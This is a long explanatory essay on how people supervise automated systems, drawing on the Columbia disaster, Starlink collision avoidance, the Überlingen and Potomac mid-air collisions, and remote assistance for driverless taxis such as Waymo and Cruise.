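Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to a NASA case study (2013), the piece was 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

The shuttle's design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding foam that could endanger the vehicle. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam had come off the same part of the tank on 7 of the 72 flights with adequate pictures, including Columbia's last. Each safe landing made the problem look more like routine maintenance. The six safe landings were weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible with a risk of disaster as high as 39% each time foam came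 off. Three months before Columbia's launch, foam from this spot had struck a booster rocket on another shuttle. Managers decided to keep flying and let the deadline for explaining the foam loss slip until after Columbia's return.

On the second day of the flight, engineers reviewing the launch film noticed the foam strike. None of the cameras had a clear view of the impact, so the engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which the US military might have been able to take. Boeing analysts estimated the damage with a program called Crater. Engineers had tested it with debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times as large. Crater predicted that the foam would have gone all the way through the heat-resistant tiles. The analysts discounted this because the program had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces.

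The analysts' reasoning about the carbon panels that formed the wing's front edge was just as weak. A similar program, calibrated with ice, predicted that debris would break through a panel at impact angles above 15 degrees. On one possible path, the foam would have hit a panel at 21 degrees. The analysts judged that the panel would hold because foam is less dense than ice. They never fully explained these uncertainties to the managers.

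Engineers made three separate requests for pictures:

- On January 17, the head of the film review group asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager.
- On January 21, a contractor's manager asked Lambert Austin, another shuttle manager, what it would take to get them.
- Later that day, Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage, asked in an e-mail to engineering managers, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

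None of these requests started with the flight dynamics officer, the controller responsible for asking the military. Hale and Austin did contact military officials, who began planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team that supervised the flight, then asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. They said no, and NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the damage assessment team, and those engineers took the cancellation as a final refusal. They couldn't justify the pictures without evidence of damage, which they needed the pictures to get.

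Ham also believed that nothing could be done for the crew even if the pictures showed damage. The board disagreed, and described a rescue and a repair that might have brought the astronauts home. No one in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the military's pictures could be, and the board found no sign that anyone had tried to find out.

The usual safeguards were in place, but they didn't protect the crew. On the second day, a manager in the engineering support room wrote in the log that there was no rush. The flight directors noted the cancellation in their handover log. These entries later helped investigators, but they didn't lead anyone to look at the wing. The Mission Management Team was required to meet daily but met only five times in 16 days. Two NASA safety officials heard about the possible request for pictures and did nothing to obtain them.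 The board called management practices "as much a cause of the accident as the foam," in a passage republished by Spaceflight Now.

Both Apollo 11 and Columbia depended on judgments made before launch. In 1969 the judgment was based on extensive tests of the computer's restart, and the engineer who understood the alarm could reach the guidance officer at once. In 2003 it was based mostly on the fact that no shuttle had yet been lost to foam, and engineers had to raise their doubts through several managers. Columbia's managers had more than two weeks, so lack of time does not explain the failure. Delay, which helps rover teams, is useful only if people use it to look for evidence.

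### When controllers cause the failure

Controllers can also disable a working spacecraft by mistake. In 1988 the Soviet probe Phobos 1 was on its way to Mars when controllers sent it a command sequence with a character missing. The sequence switched off the thrusters that kept the probe's solar panels pointed at the Sun. Its batteries ran down, and controllers never regained contact. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty, 2021) lists Phobos 1 among several space programs with a history of operator error.

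NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because of an error in software on the ground. One program calculated the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, while the navigators' software expected newton seconds, a unit about 4.45 times smaller. The navigators therefore underestimated how much each firing had changed the spacecraft's path. They meant it to pass about 226 kilometers above Mars, but it came within about 57 kilometers, too deep in the atmosphere to survive. As with Columbia, some people had noticed signs of trouble during the flight but did not get the organization to act on them. NASA's investigators found that the navigators who saw inconsistencies had relied on e-mail instead of the formal procedure for reporting problems.

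More staff would not necessarily have caught either error. A spacecraft can reject a command that would leave it without power, and engineers can test a command in a simulator first, as the Mars rover teams do. But a simulator that uses the same wrong units as the navigators will not reveal their mistake, so the check has to be independent.

### Satellite fleets too large for a control room

Mission control has many people for each vehicle. SpaceX's Starlink internet service had more than 9,000 satellites in low orbit by late 2025. They often have to avoid debris and other spacecraft, and onboard software carries out the maneuvers.

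SpaceX reports the number of these maneuvers to the US Federal Communications Commission every six months. The first two figures below come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), the third from de Selding's *SpaceX*, and the last from the company's filing (SpaceX, 2026).

| Six months ending | Avoidance maneuvers |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
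| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The latest figure equals one maneuver every 76 seconds, day and night. If people spent 15 minutes reviewing each one, they would have about 12 under review at any moment. A large team could do that, but it would be reviewing much the same decision more than a thousand times a day.

The number of maneuvers is a poor measure of danger. A Starlink satellite moves when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000. If the risk before each of the 207,152 maneuvers had been exactly 3 in 10 million, skipping them all would have carried about a 6% chance of a collision, though some of the risks were certainly larger. SpaceX has also tightened its threshold over the years, which adds maneuvers even if the orbits are no more crowded.

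People still make the decisions that apply to many satellites at once. They set the threshold, which works like a flight rule that the satellite carries out itself. They also decide when to retire satellites, sometimes because a part seems likely to fail. SpaceX coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the latest six months. When another company's satellite has to pass through Starlink's orbits, the two companies typically agree that the other satellite will move if there is plenty of time, and Starlink will move if a risk remains shortly before the closest approach. This agreement keeps both satellites from dodging at once and means the companies don't have to negotiate every encounter.

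SpaceX reported 22 cases during the same period where a satellite did not reduce the collision risk as intended, or about one for every 9,400 maneuvers. It attributed 19 of them to late or unreliable predictions of the other object's position, and three to an outage of the website that distributes collision warnings. The company classified these cases itself, and few competitors publish comparable figures. Still, they suggest that the weak point is the information the satellites receive, and a person approving each maneuver would have had the same bad data.

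Starlink also has a fallback that a crewed spacecraft lacks. Its satellites fly so low that air resistance eventually brings down a dead one. SpaceX estimated that a satellite that failed in June 2026 would fall out of orbit in about ten months. Until then it can't maneuver, so other satellites have to avoid it.

This success for automation is consistent with Shneiderman's view that proven designs for well-understood tasks may need less supervision. Avoiding a collision is a narrow task with a measurable risk and a standard response. A satellite with an unfamiliar fault still needs an engineer, and a defect shared by thousands of satellites could produce more such faults than the engineers could handle.

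### Quiet shifts and expert staff

As satellites take over routine work, their operators have less to do. Heinrich and colleagues describe operators who often spend entire shifts checking a satellite's health and updating its position data. When an alarm sounds, they have to confirm that the satellite has switched to its backup equipment, find the cause and restore normal service. The review warns that long quiet periods can make people bored and too trusting of the automation, and that night work makes this worse. It cites a study of Japanese flight controllers for the International Space Station, in which night-shift controllers had the most trouble with fatigue and sleep.

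There is little direct evidence that boredom has caused satellite failures. Heinrich and colleagues found few studies of satellite operators, and their review draws mainly on aviation, drones, medicine and shipping. Military satellite programs are often secret, so accidents may go unpublished. Research in other fields shows that people monitoring a system in a group, as in a control room, can miss more than someone monitoring it alone, because each relies on the others. Giving each controller a separate system and polling controllers by name should reduce this effect, although the review does not test either practice.

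Simulations may be the best remedy because they let controllers practice handling failures when the real spacecraft has none. But they take time, and even a large expert staff can lose its readiness if the organization postpones practice. Seven of Columbia's flight controllers lacked current certifications during its last flight, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected the crowded launch schedule to keep delaying recertification.

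This limits what other organizations can copy from mission control. Apollo 11 had a rehearsed response, a single landing to support and experts who could answer in seconds. NASA also had many experts during Columbia's flight, but it had no tested way to judge such a large foam strike and no reliable way for engineers to get their doubts to the people in charge. With 20 controllers for each satellite, Starlink would need 180,000 people on every shift. A company with thousands of machines can still run a control room, but its staff will mostly set rules and handle exceptions.

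## Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers can handle many aircraft at once because every airliner carries a crew to fly it. The controller decides where an aircraft may go and radios the pilots, who usually fly it there by setting a new heading or altitude on the autopilot. The crew can keep flying if they lose contact with the controller. Shneiderman modeled his proposed regional centers for supervising cars on air traffic control, but controllers never operate the aircraft themselves.

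### How controllers keep aircraft apart

Controllers divide the sky into sectors, blocks of airspace with fixed borders. One controller or a small team is responsible for each sector and talks to its pilots by radio. Their first duty is to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, known as separation. At cruising altitude, two airliners must usually be at least 5 nautical miles (9 kilometers) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet (300 meters) apart vertically. Near airports, the horizontal minimum is often 3 nautical miles.

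A pilot needs a clearance, or permission, to follow a route, change altitude or land. The pilot repeats each clearance aloud so that the controller can catch a misheard number. When a flight approaches the edge of a sector, the controller hands it off to the next one and tells the crew to change frequency. Busy sectors often have two controllers. In the Zurich control center, one talked to the pilots and watched the radar while the other compared flight plans to find conflicts in advance, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). (The BFU is Germany's aircraft accident investigation bureau.)

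A controller can follow only a limited number of aircraft at once. For each high-altitude sector, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a number, usually no more than about 18, above which managers review the traffic. They can split the sector between two teams, send flights around it, require more distance between arriving aircraft, or hold departures on the ground. These measures, called flow management, keep the workload within what the available controllers can handle, but they delay passengers.

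### What the computers do

Computers on the ground combine signals from several radars, track each aircraft, label it with its flight plan and warn controllers of conflicts. Zurich's system displayed a warning two minutes before two aircraft would come too close, and sounded an alarm once they were within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. The controller then decided what to do.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works aboard the aircraft and does not involve the controller. It sends radio signals that other aircraft's transponders reply to automatically. TCAS works out distance from the time each reply takes, finds the bearing with a directional antenna, and reads the altitude from the reply. Every second, it recalculates how soon another aircraft will be closest. At cruising altitude, it warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds before that moment.

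If the danger remains at about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory," a spoken and displayed instruction such as "climb, climb." The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilot should respond within five seconds.

This reverses the division of labor in robotic surgery. The computer gathers the information, analyzes it and chooses the action, and the person carries it out. On some newer Airbus airliners, the autopilot can also fly the maneuver.

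### The Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. Controllers in Zurich managed this part of German airspace under an arrangement between the German and Swiss air navigation services.

Two controllers were on duty that night. At about 11:15 p.m., when traffic had thinned, one went to rest in a lounge too far away to hear a call for help. Night shifts had worked this way for years, and managers knew about it. The remaining controller had to do both jobs in the sector and some of the supervisor's duties.

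Technicians were changing the center's computers at the same time. Their work put the radar into a backup mode without the visual conflict warning and raised the required horizontal separation to 7 nautical miles. It also cut off the main telephone lines to neighboring centers. The controllers had not read the written instructions, which did not explain these effects. Two extra staff members were in the room to help, but no one had told the controller why they were there.

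At 11:29:50 the Boeing reached 36,000 feet, the altitude the controller had cleared it to. Twenty-one seconds later the Tupolev's crew called in at the same altitude. The aircraft were about 64 nautical miles apart, on paths that crossed at right angles, and the controller did not notice the conflict. The controller also had to guide a delayed Airbus approaching the nearby Friedrichshafen airport, using the next workstation and a different frequency, and tried seven times to phone the airport on a backup line that had failed.

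A computer in Karlsruhe, Germany, detected the conflict at 11:33:24. Controllers there tried eleven times to phone Zurich but could not get through. The Zurich controller had until 11:33:49 to tell the Tupolev to descend and keep the aircraft properly separated, but gave the instruction a minute late.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of traffic |
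| 43 | The controller began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend 1,000 feet quickly |
| 36 | TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's crew was already starting down |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb; the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeated the order to descend, then gave the wrong position for the Boeing |
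| 22 | TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported its TCAS descent; the controller was busy with the Airbus and did not hear |
| 8 | TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet |

Simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. Without TCAS, the controller's late instruction would probably have prevented the collision too, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision and would have passed well below a Boeing that stayed level. Instead, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided.

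The controller could not see that the plans conflicted, because TCAS did not send its instructions to the ground and the radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. The radar did not clearly show the Boeing descending until 8 seconds before the collision.

The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's maneuver against TCAS as the immediate causes. It also blamed contradictory international rules on TCAS and the Swiss company's tolerance of one-person night shifts. In May 2001, two aircraft had come too close while the same controller was working alone. The company held a 30-minute debriefing and added a distance scale to the radar screens, but it continued to leave one controller alone.

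The BFU found no reason to doubt the controller's general competence. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed the controller. A Swiss court convicted four of the company's managers of negligent manslaughter in 2007.

### When the machine outranks the controller

The crew of the Tupolev had conflicting guidance. The plane's operating manual prohibited maneuvers contrary to TCAS instructions but described the controller's instructions as the main protection against collisions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, told pilots to use their "best judgement" in resolving a conflict. The crew had studied TCAS in a classroom but had never practiced with it in a simulator.

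An earlier warning came in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew obeyed a controller's mistaken order to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. About 100 people were injured when the pilots swerved at the last moment.

Since ICAO changed its rules in 2003, pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots trained in the United States already did this, according to *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* on the pilots' website Code7700. Once a pilot reports a TCAS maneuver, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that it is returning to its clearance.

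The rule that pilots obey TCAS is hard to reconcile with the view that a person should always have the last word. Shneiderman accepts computer control when there is no time for a human to intervene, as with an airbag. But TCAS gives pilots about half a minute, and the Tupolev's crew used some of it to discuss what to do, so lack of time is only part of the reason to obey. Pilots also need to obey because each crew knows only its own half of a joint plan, and a pilot who departs from it for what seems a good reason can fly into an aircraft that is following it. The BFU concluded that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give."

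People control the collision-avoidance system TCAS in advance, by designing it and writing the rule that pilots must follow its instructions, though a pilot may still refuse an instruction that would stall the aircraft. But this moves the decision from the person at the controls to the institution that made the rule. Designers who insist that an operator must be free to overrule the machine at any moment would have to reject TCAS, which is mandatory on large airliners.

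The case for obeying TCAS also depends on how narrow its task is and how well engineers understand its failures. At Überlingen, TCAS did not reverse its instructions when both aircraft descended. Engineers had already designed a modification for such cases. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, calculated that the modification would have kept the aircraft apart if the Boeing's crew had followed the reversed instruction. European regulators did not require a version of this fix on existing airliners until December 2015.

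Near the ground, TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories, partly because an instruction to descend could cause a crash. It can still warn of traffic, but the crew has to decide what to do.

### The collision near Reagan airport

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines jet descending through this zone hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

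One controller was responsible for airplanes and helicopters around the airport. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was 6.5 nautical miles away and circling to land on runway 33. Poor reception cut out the word "circling." The Army instructor pilot reported having the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, meaning the helicopter pilots would watch the jet and keep clear of it themselves. The controller agreed.

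The jet was one of five airplanes approaching from the south in the dark. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) concludes that the instructor had not positively identified it. Visual separation had moved responsibility for avoiding the collision from the controller to a crew that did not know which lights were the jet's.

The tower's computer sounded a conflict alert just over 20 seconds before the collision. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that." The instructor again reported having the traffic in sight.

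The controller should have given each crew a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and an instruction, such as to turn or climb. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, explains that a question takes less mental effort than a full alert. The NTSB found that a standard alert to either crew could have led it to act immediately to avoid the collision. The computer's warning reached the controller, who was overloaded and turned it into a weak instruction.

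#### Workload in the tower

The controller was handling 12 aircraft about 90 seconds before the collision, and exchanged 29 radio transmissions with crews in the last two minutes. If the airplane and helicopter positions had been separate, one controller would have had seven airplanes and another five helicopters. The controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes earlier and considered asking for the positions to be split, but a helicopter then left the area and the workload seemed manageable.

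The tower was below its target for total staff, but it had enough people that night to staff the two positions separately. Combining them was the supervisor's decision. The supervisor had been in that role for more than two hours without a break and did not notice the traffic building up. Controllers' breaks are strictly enforced under their union contract, which does not cover supervisors. NTSB chairwoman Homendy cites a simulation in which people took longer to detect complex conflicts after more than 90 minutes on a task.

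Adding a second controller also means the two must coordinate, and some of the tower's controllers preferred the combined position for that reason. The NTSB still concluded that the traffic that evening required two people.

#### The route and the near misses

The NTSB began its statement of probable cause with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to the approach path for runway 33. No procedure kept helicopters and airplanes apart where the route and the approach path met, and the FAA had not done the regular reviews of the route that its own rules required. Airline pilots' charts did not show the helicopter routes. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed wrongly believed that staying at or below the route's maximum altitude would separate them from airliners.

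The helicopter was also above that maximum, which was 200 feet at this point. The collision happened at about 278 feet. The Army had not made sure its pilots understood how far off an altimeter could be and still meet the standards.

The FAA had ample evidence of the danger. In March 2025, NTSB investigators reported that airplanes and helicopters had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 times a day. In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. Controllers had raised concerns about the route and recommended changes, but the FAA did not act on them. Each close encounter that ended safely made the practice seem more normal, as happened with the foam that struck the space shuttles.

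Better collision avoidance equipment might have helped. The jet's TCAS gave a traffic warning but no instruction, because the jet was too low. In simulations of the accident, a newer system that can give instructions at lower altitudes told the jet's crew to maneuver, reducing the risk of a collision by more than 90%. The helicopter crew had tablets that could have sounded a warning 48 seconds before the collision, but the sound did not reach the pilots' helmets. The jet's pilots saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

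### Outages, staffing and modernization

Controllers also need working radar and radios. On April 28, 2025, the controllers in Philadelphia who guide flights to and from Newark lost both for up to 90 seconds. Their radar screens failed again for about 90 seconds on May 9. The FAA had moved this work from Long Island to Philadelphia in 2024, partly to ease a staffing shortage, but the radar data still traveled over lines from New York.

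No aircraft collided, because crews could keep flying on their last clearances and TCAS still worked. A loss of contact is much less dangerous when there are pilots on board. Several controllers took leave to recover from the stress of the outages, which made the staffing shortage worse, and the FAA limited flights at Newark for months.

The shortage of controllers is nationwide. In 2025 the FAA was about 3,500 below its target. It hired 2,235 trainees in fiscal 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring*). Trainees commonly need two to three years to qualify, and many never do, so most of these recruits cannot yet relieve working controllers. Shortages were still affecting several major airports in June (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief*).

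Pay alone has not solved the staffing problem. Median pay is $148,000, and the FAA can hire only US citizens, while Australia, Qatar and others recruit abroad (John 2026, *'One of the highest-stress occupations'*). The FAA could hold down workload by limiting flights, as it did at Newark, but airlines and passengers object to fewer flights and longer delays.

Congress provided $12.5 billion in July 2025 to start replacing old radars, radios, copper telephone lines and software. The government aims to finish the new system by the end of 2028. In December 2026, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford briefed a House subcommittee on the upgrades still needed.

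Bedford also explained why flights had stopped across the country in November. *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (Chappell, 2026) reports that a federal contractor accidentally triggered the shutdown while trying to solve a network problem. Keeping aircraft on the ground was a safe response, but it depends on someone noticing the failure. At Zurich in 2002, technicians had also disabled equipment while working on the system, but traffic continued and the controller did not know what was missing.

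AI has so far had a larger role in studying air traffic than in directing it. Since the Washington collision, the FAA has used machine learning to search incident reports and flight data for other places where helicopters and airplanes come too close. In Britain, the research project Bluebird has tested AI agents that direct traffic in a simulation of real airspace. If an AI controller were used, pilots and human controllers would need to know in advance whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict, a problem that TCAS exposed at Überlingen.

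### Where the safety record comes from

These accidents are rare. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade group, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in about 5.8 million. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the worldwide risk of death was one per 13.7 million passenger boardings from 2018 to 2022. From 1968 to 1977 it was one per 350,000, about 39 times as high.

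The control room alone cannot account for most of that improvement. Controllers were already using radar to separate airliners in the 1970s, although their equipment has improved since, and most airline accidents are not mid-air collisions. More reliable engines, better simulator training for pilots and automatic warnings of nearby terrain also made flying safer. No one has worked out exactly how much each change contributed, and many came from the same process of reporting problems, investigating accidents and changing the rules.

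The modern reporting system grew out of a failure to share a warning between airlines. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

NASA has run a confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Airlines and controllers have similar programs. Computers also search aircraft position data for close encounters, so the FAA does not have to wait for someone to report one.

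Certification is meant to catch problems before anyone flies. Regulators approve aircraft designs and equipment, and pilots and controllers must pass tests and medical examinations. Certification can fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. It can also miss problems in how the parts work together. Both aircraft at Überlingen had approved, working TCAS equipment and licensed crews, but the rules were unclear about what crews should do when TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions.

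Independent investigators look for such gaps after an accident. The BFU and the NTSB do not run air traffic control, so they can criticize the organizations that do, but they can only recommend changes. In 2016 the NTSB asked the FAA to train controllers using two midair collisions from the previous year as case studies. The FAA gave some related training in 2017 but left out those cases, and later declined to do more. Homendy reports that none of the controllers involved in the 2025 collision recognized the term "threat and error management," the name of the method the 2017 training was supposed to teach.

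The FAA both operates and regulates US air traffic control. In Washington, the same agency was responsible for the helicopter route, for the data on near misses and for deciding whether to act. On March 14, 2025, six weeks after the collision, it removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts.

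## Remote assistance centers for driverless taxis

Staff in remote centers for driverless taxis answer queries sent by individual cars and do not direct traffic. Shneiderman had forecast regional centers more like those of air traffic control. In February 2026, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 70 people on duty to help its 3,000 cars, and its software did all the driving.

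Shneiderman also listed special cases that designers of such cars would have to plan for, including construction zones and directions from police or firefighters. Waymo's most public failures in 2025 and 2026 involved similar cases, namely a city emergency, construction closures and highway patrol officers holding back traffic.

### Driving, assisting and monitoring from a distance

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates the car over a data link. In remote assistance, a person answers queries sent by the car or suggests a path while the software keeps driving. Fleet monitoring means watching many cars for signs of trouble without waiting for a query. Of the three, it is closest to the centers in Shneiderman's forecast.

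In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote staff, and they described mostly remote assistance. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, compares its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. If no one answers a truck's request, the truck is supposed to reach safety by itself, for instance by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, 2026). Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers in *Advice, not control* (2026), because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's agents do not continuously monitor any car.

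Tesla allows more direct control than the others. As a last resort, its operators can take over a car that is stopped or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, monitors its fleet but does not let operators drive. It also tracks how busy its operators are and reduces the number of available taxis if the operators can't keep up.

| Company | Where the operators work | Remote driving | One-way delay |
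|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, apart from a 2 mph tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder, unused outside training as of February 2026 | Median of 150 milliseconds from US centers, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | Usually 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |

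### How a Waymo car gets help

If a driverless taxi comes to a half-closed street and its software can't determine which lane is open, the software sends a question and the camera view to a pool of remote agents. The system assigns a free agent with the right certification. The newsletter Changing Lanes describes how such an exchange might go. The agent looks at the pictures and answers that the right lane is closed but the left one is open. The software compares this answer with the sensor data. The car then takes the left lane, requests clarification, or rejects the advice and stays where it is.

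Agents can also propose a path for the car to follow, according to a Waymo description quoted by The Autopian. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a case in which the car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the agent suggested rejoining the road, and the car did so. Waymo says agents answer within seconds on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before the agent replies. The agent then returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city.

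Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation don't include the case where a person proposes a path and the car can reject it. When the car instead asks for confirmation, it has a plan and waits for a person to approve it, as at level 5. Waymo calls both kinds of help "advice," but a car that waits for approval can't move until someone gives it.

The software's veto also offers limited protection. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The software can reject a path when the car's sensors detect a cyclist there, but if it requests help because it can't interpret a scene, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

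### Operators, cars and delay

In February 2026 Waymo had about 43 cars for each agent on duty. Some of those cars were parked at any moment, so distance is a better guide to the workload. The fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour an agent was on duty.

Cruise, a General Motors company that competed with Waymo in San Francisco, used more remote assistants per car than Waymo. It told CNBC in November 2023 that it had about one for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Each car opened a session every four to five miles, and sessions took up 2 to 4% of driving time. If Waymo's cars had needed help that often in 2026, each agent would have received a request every 40 to 55 seconds. Agents could perhaps manage this if every answer took only a few seconds. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen substantially, but outsiders cannot check this because all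 seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene.

According to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026), Waymo had 4,000 to 4,500 cars in service by October 2026 and aims for about 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty at all times, though Waymo expects to need fewer as the software improves. Every request costs money, so Waymo also has a financial reason to reduce how often its cars request help. Fewer requests are an improvement if the software has become more capable, but not if engineers have only made it less cautious.

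Transmitting a question to the Philippines and the answer back takes about half a second, more than twice the delay that surgeons can generally tolerate. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo replies that delay matters much less for remote assistance because the software keeps control of the car. This is a good answer for a car stopped at a closed lane, because most of its wait depends on how soon an agent is free and how long the agent takes to understand the scene.

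About half of Waymo's remote assistance agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driver's licenses. Senator Markey's office objects that they haven't passed a US driving test. Waymo says it trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive, and that a US team handles collisions and contact with the police.

### The Cruise accident of October 2023

Some decisions must be made faster than any remote agent can respond. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

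Driverless cars often pull over as a fallback, but this time doing so made the injuries worse. A person viewing the camera images might have told the car to stay still, but only if the software had waited for an answer. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology and of initially failing to disclose the dragging, which Cruise disputed. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

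### The San Francisco power cut

Two years after the Cruise accident, Waymo's cars caused problems by waiting. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request for an agent to confirm that the car can go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution" and that they had worked in smaller outages.

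Waymo (2026) gave its account of the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. The city replied in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights failed |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reaching the substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it |
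| About 3 p.m. | Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers slowed |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance set out and met a disabled Waymo car, which delayed it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers called Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and were still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended its taxi service |
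| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city received the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some news reports mistook the number of stops for the number of stalled cars. The count includes ordinary traffic delays, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo's cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day.

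Even so, city records indicate a real disruption. San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six reported the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. The true number is probably higher, because transit controllers mentioned other cases that no one had time to write down.

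The backlog of requests, which Waymo mainly blames for the trouble, can't explain all of it, because the car at the substation was blocking firefighters more than two hours before the surge. The hotline for police and firefighters failed too. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. When San Francisco had activated its emergency center in June 2025, Waymo had responded only after a text from the mayor.

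Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo kept taking passengers for almost an hour after requests surged. By then some of its cars were blocking others, and Stanford CIS, a research center on internet law, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is hard for agents who help each car separately. Operators in a regional center of the kind Shneiderman imagined would have seen the whole street network and could have kept cars out of the area before the streets filled.

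#### Changes after the power cut

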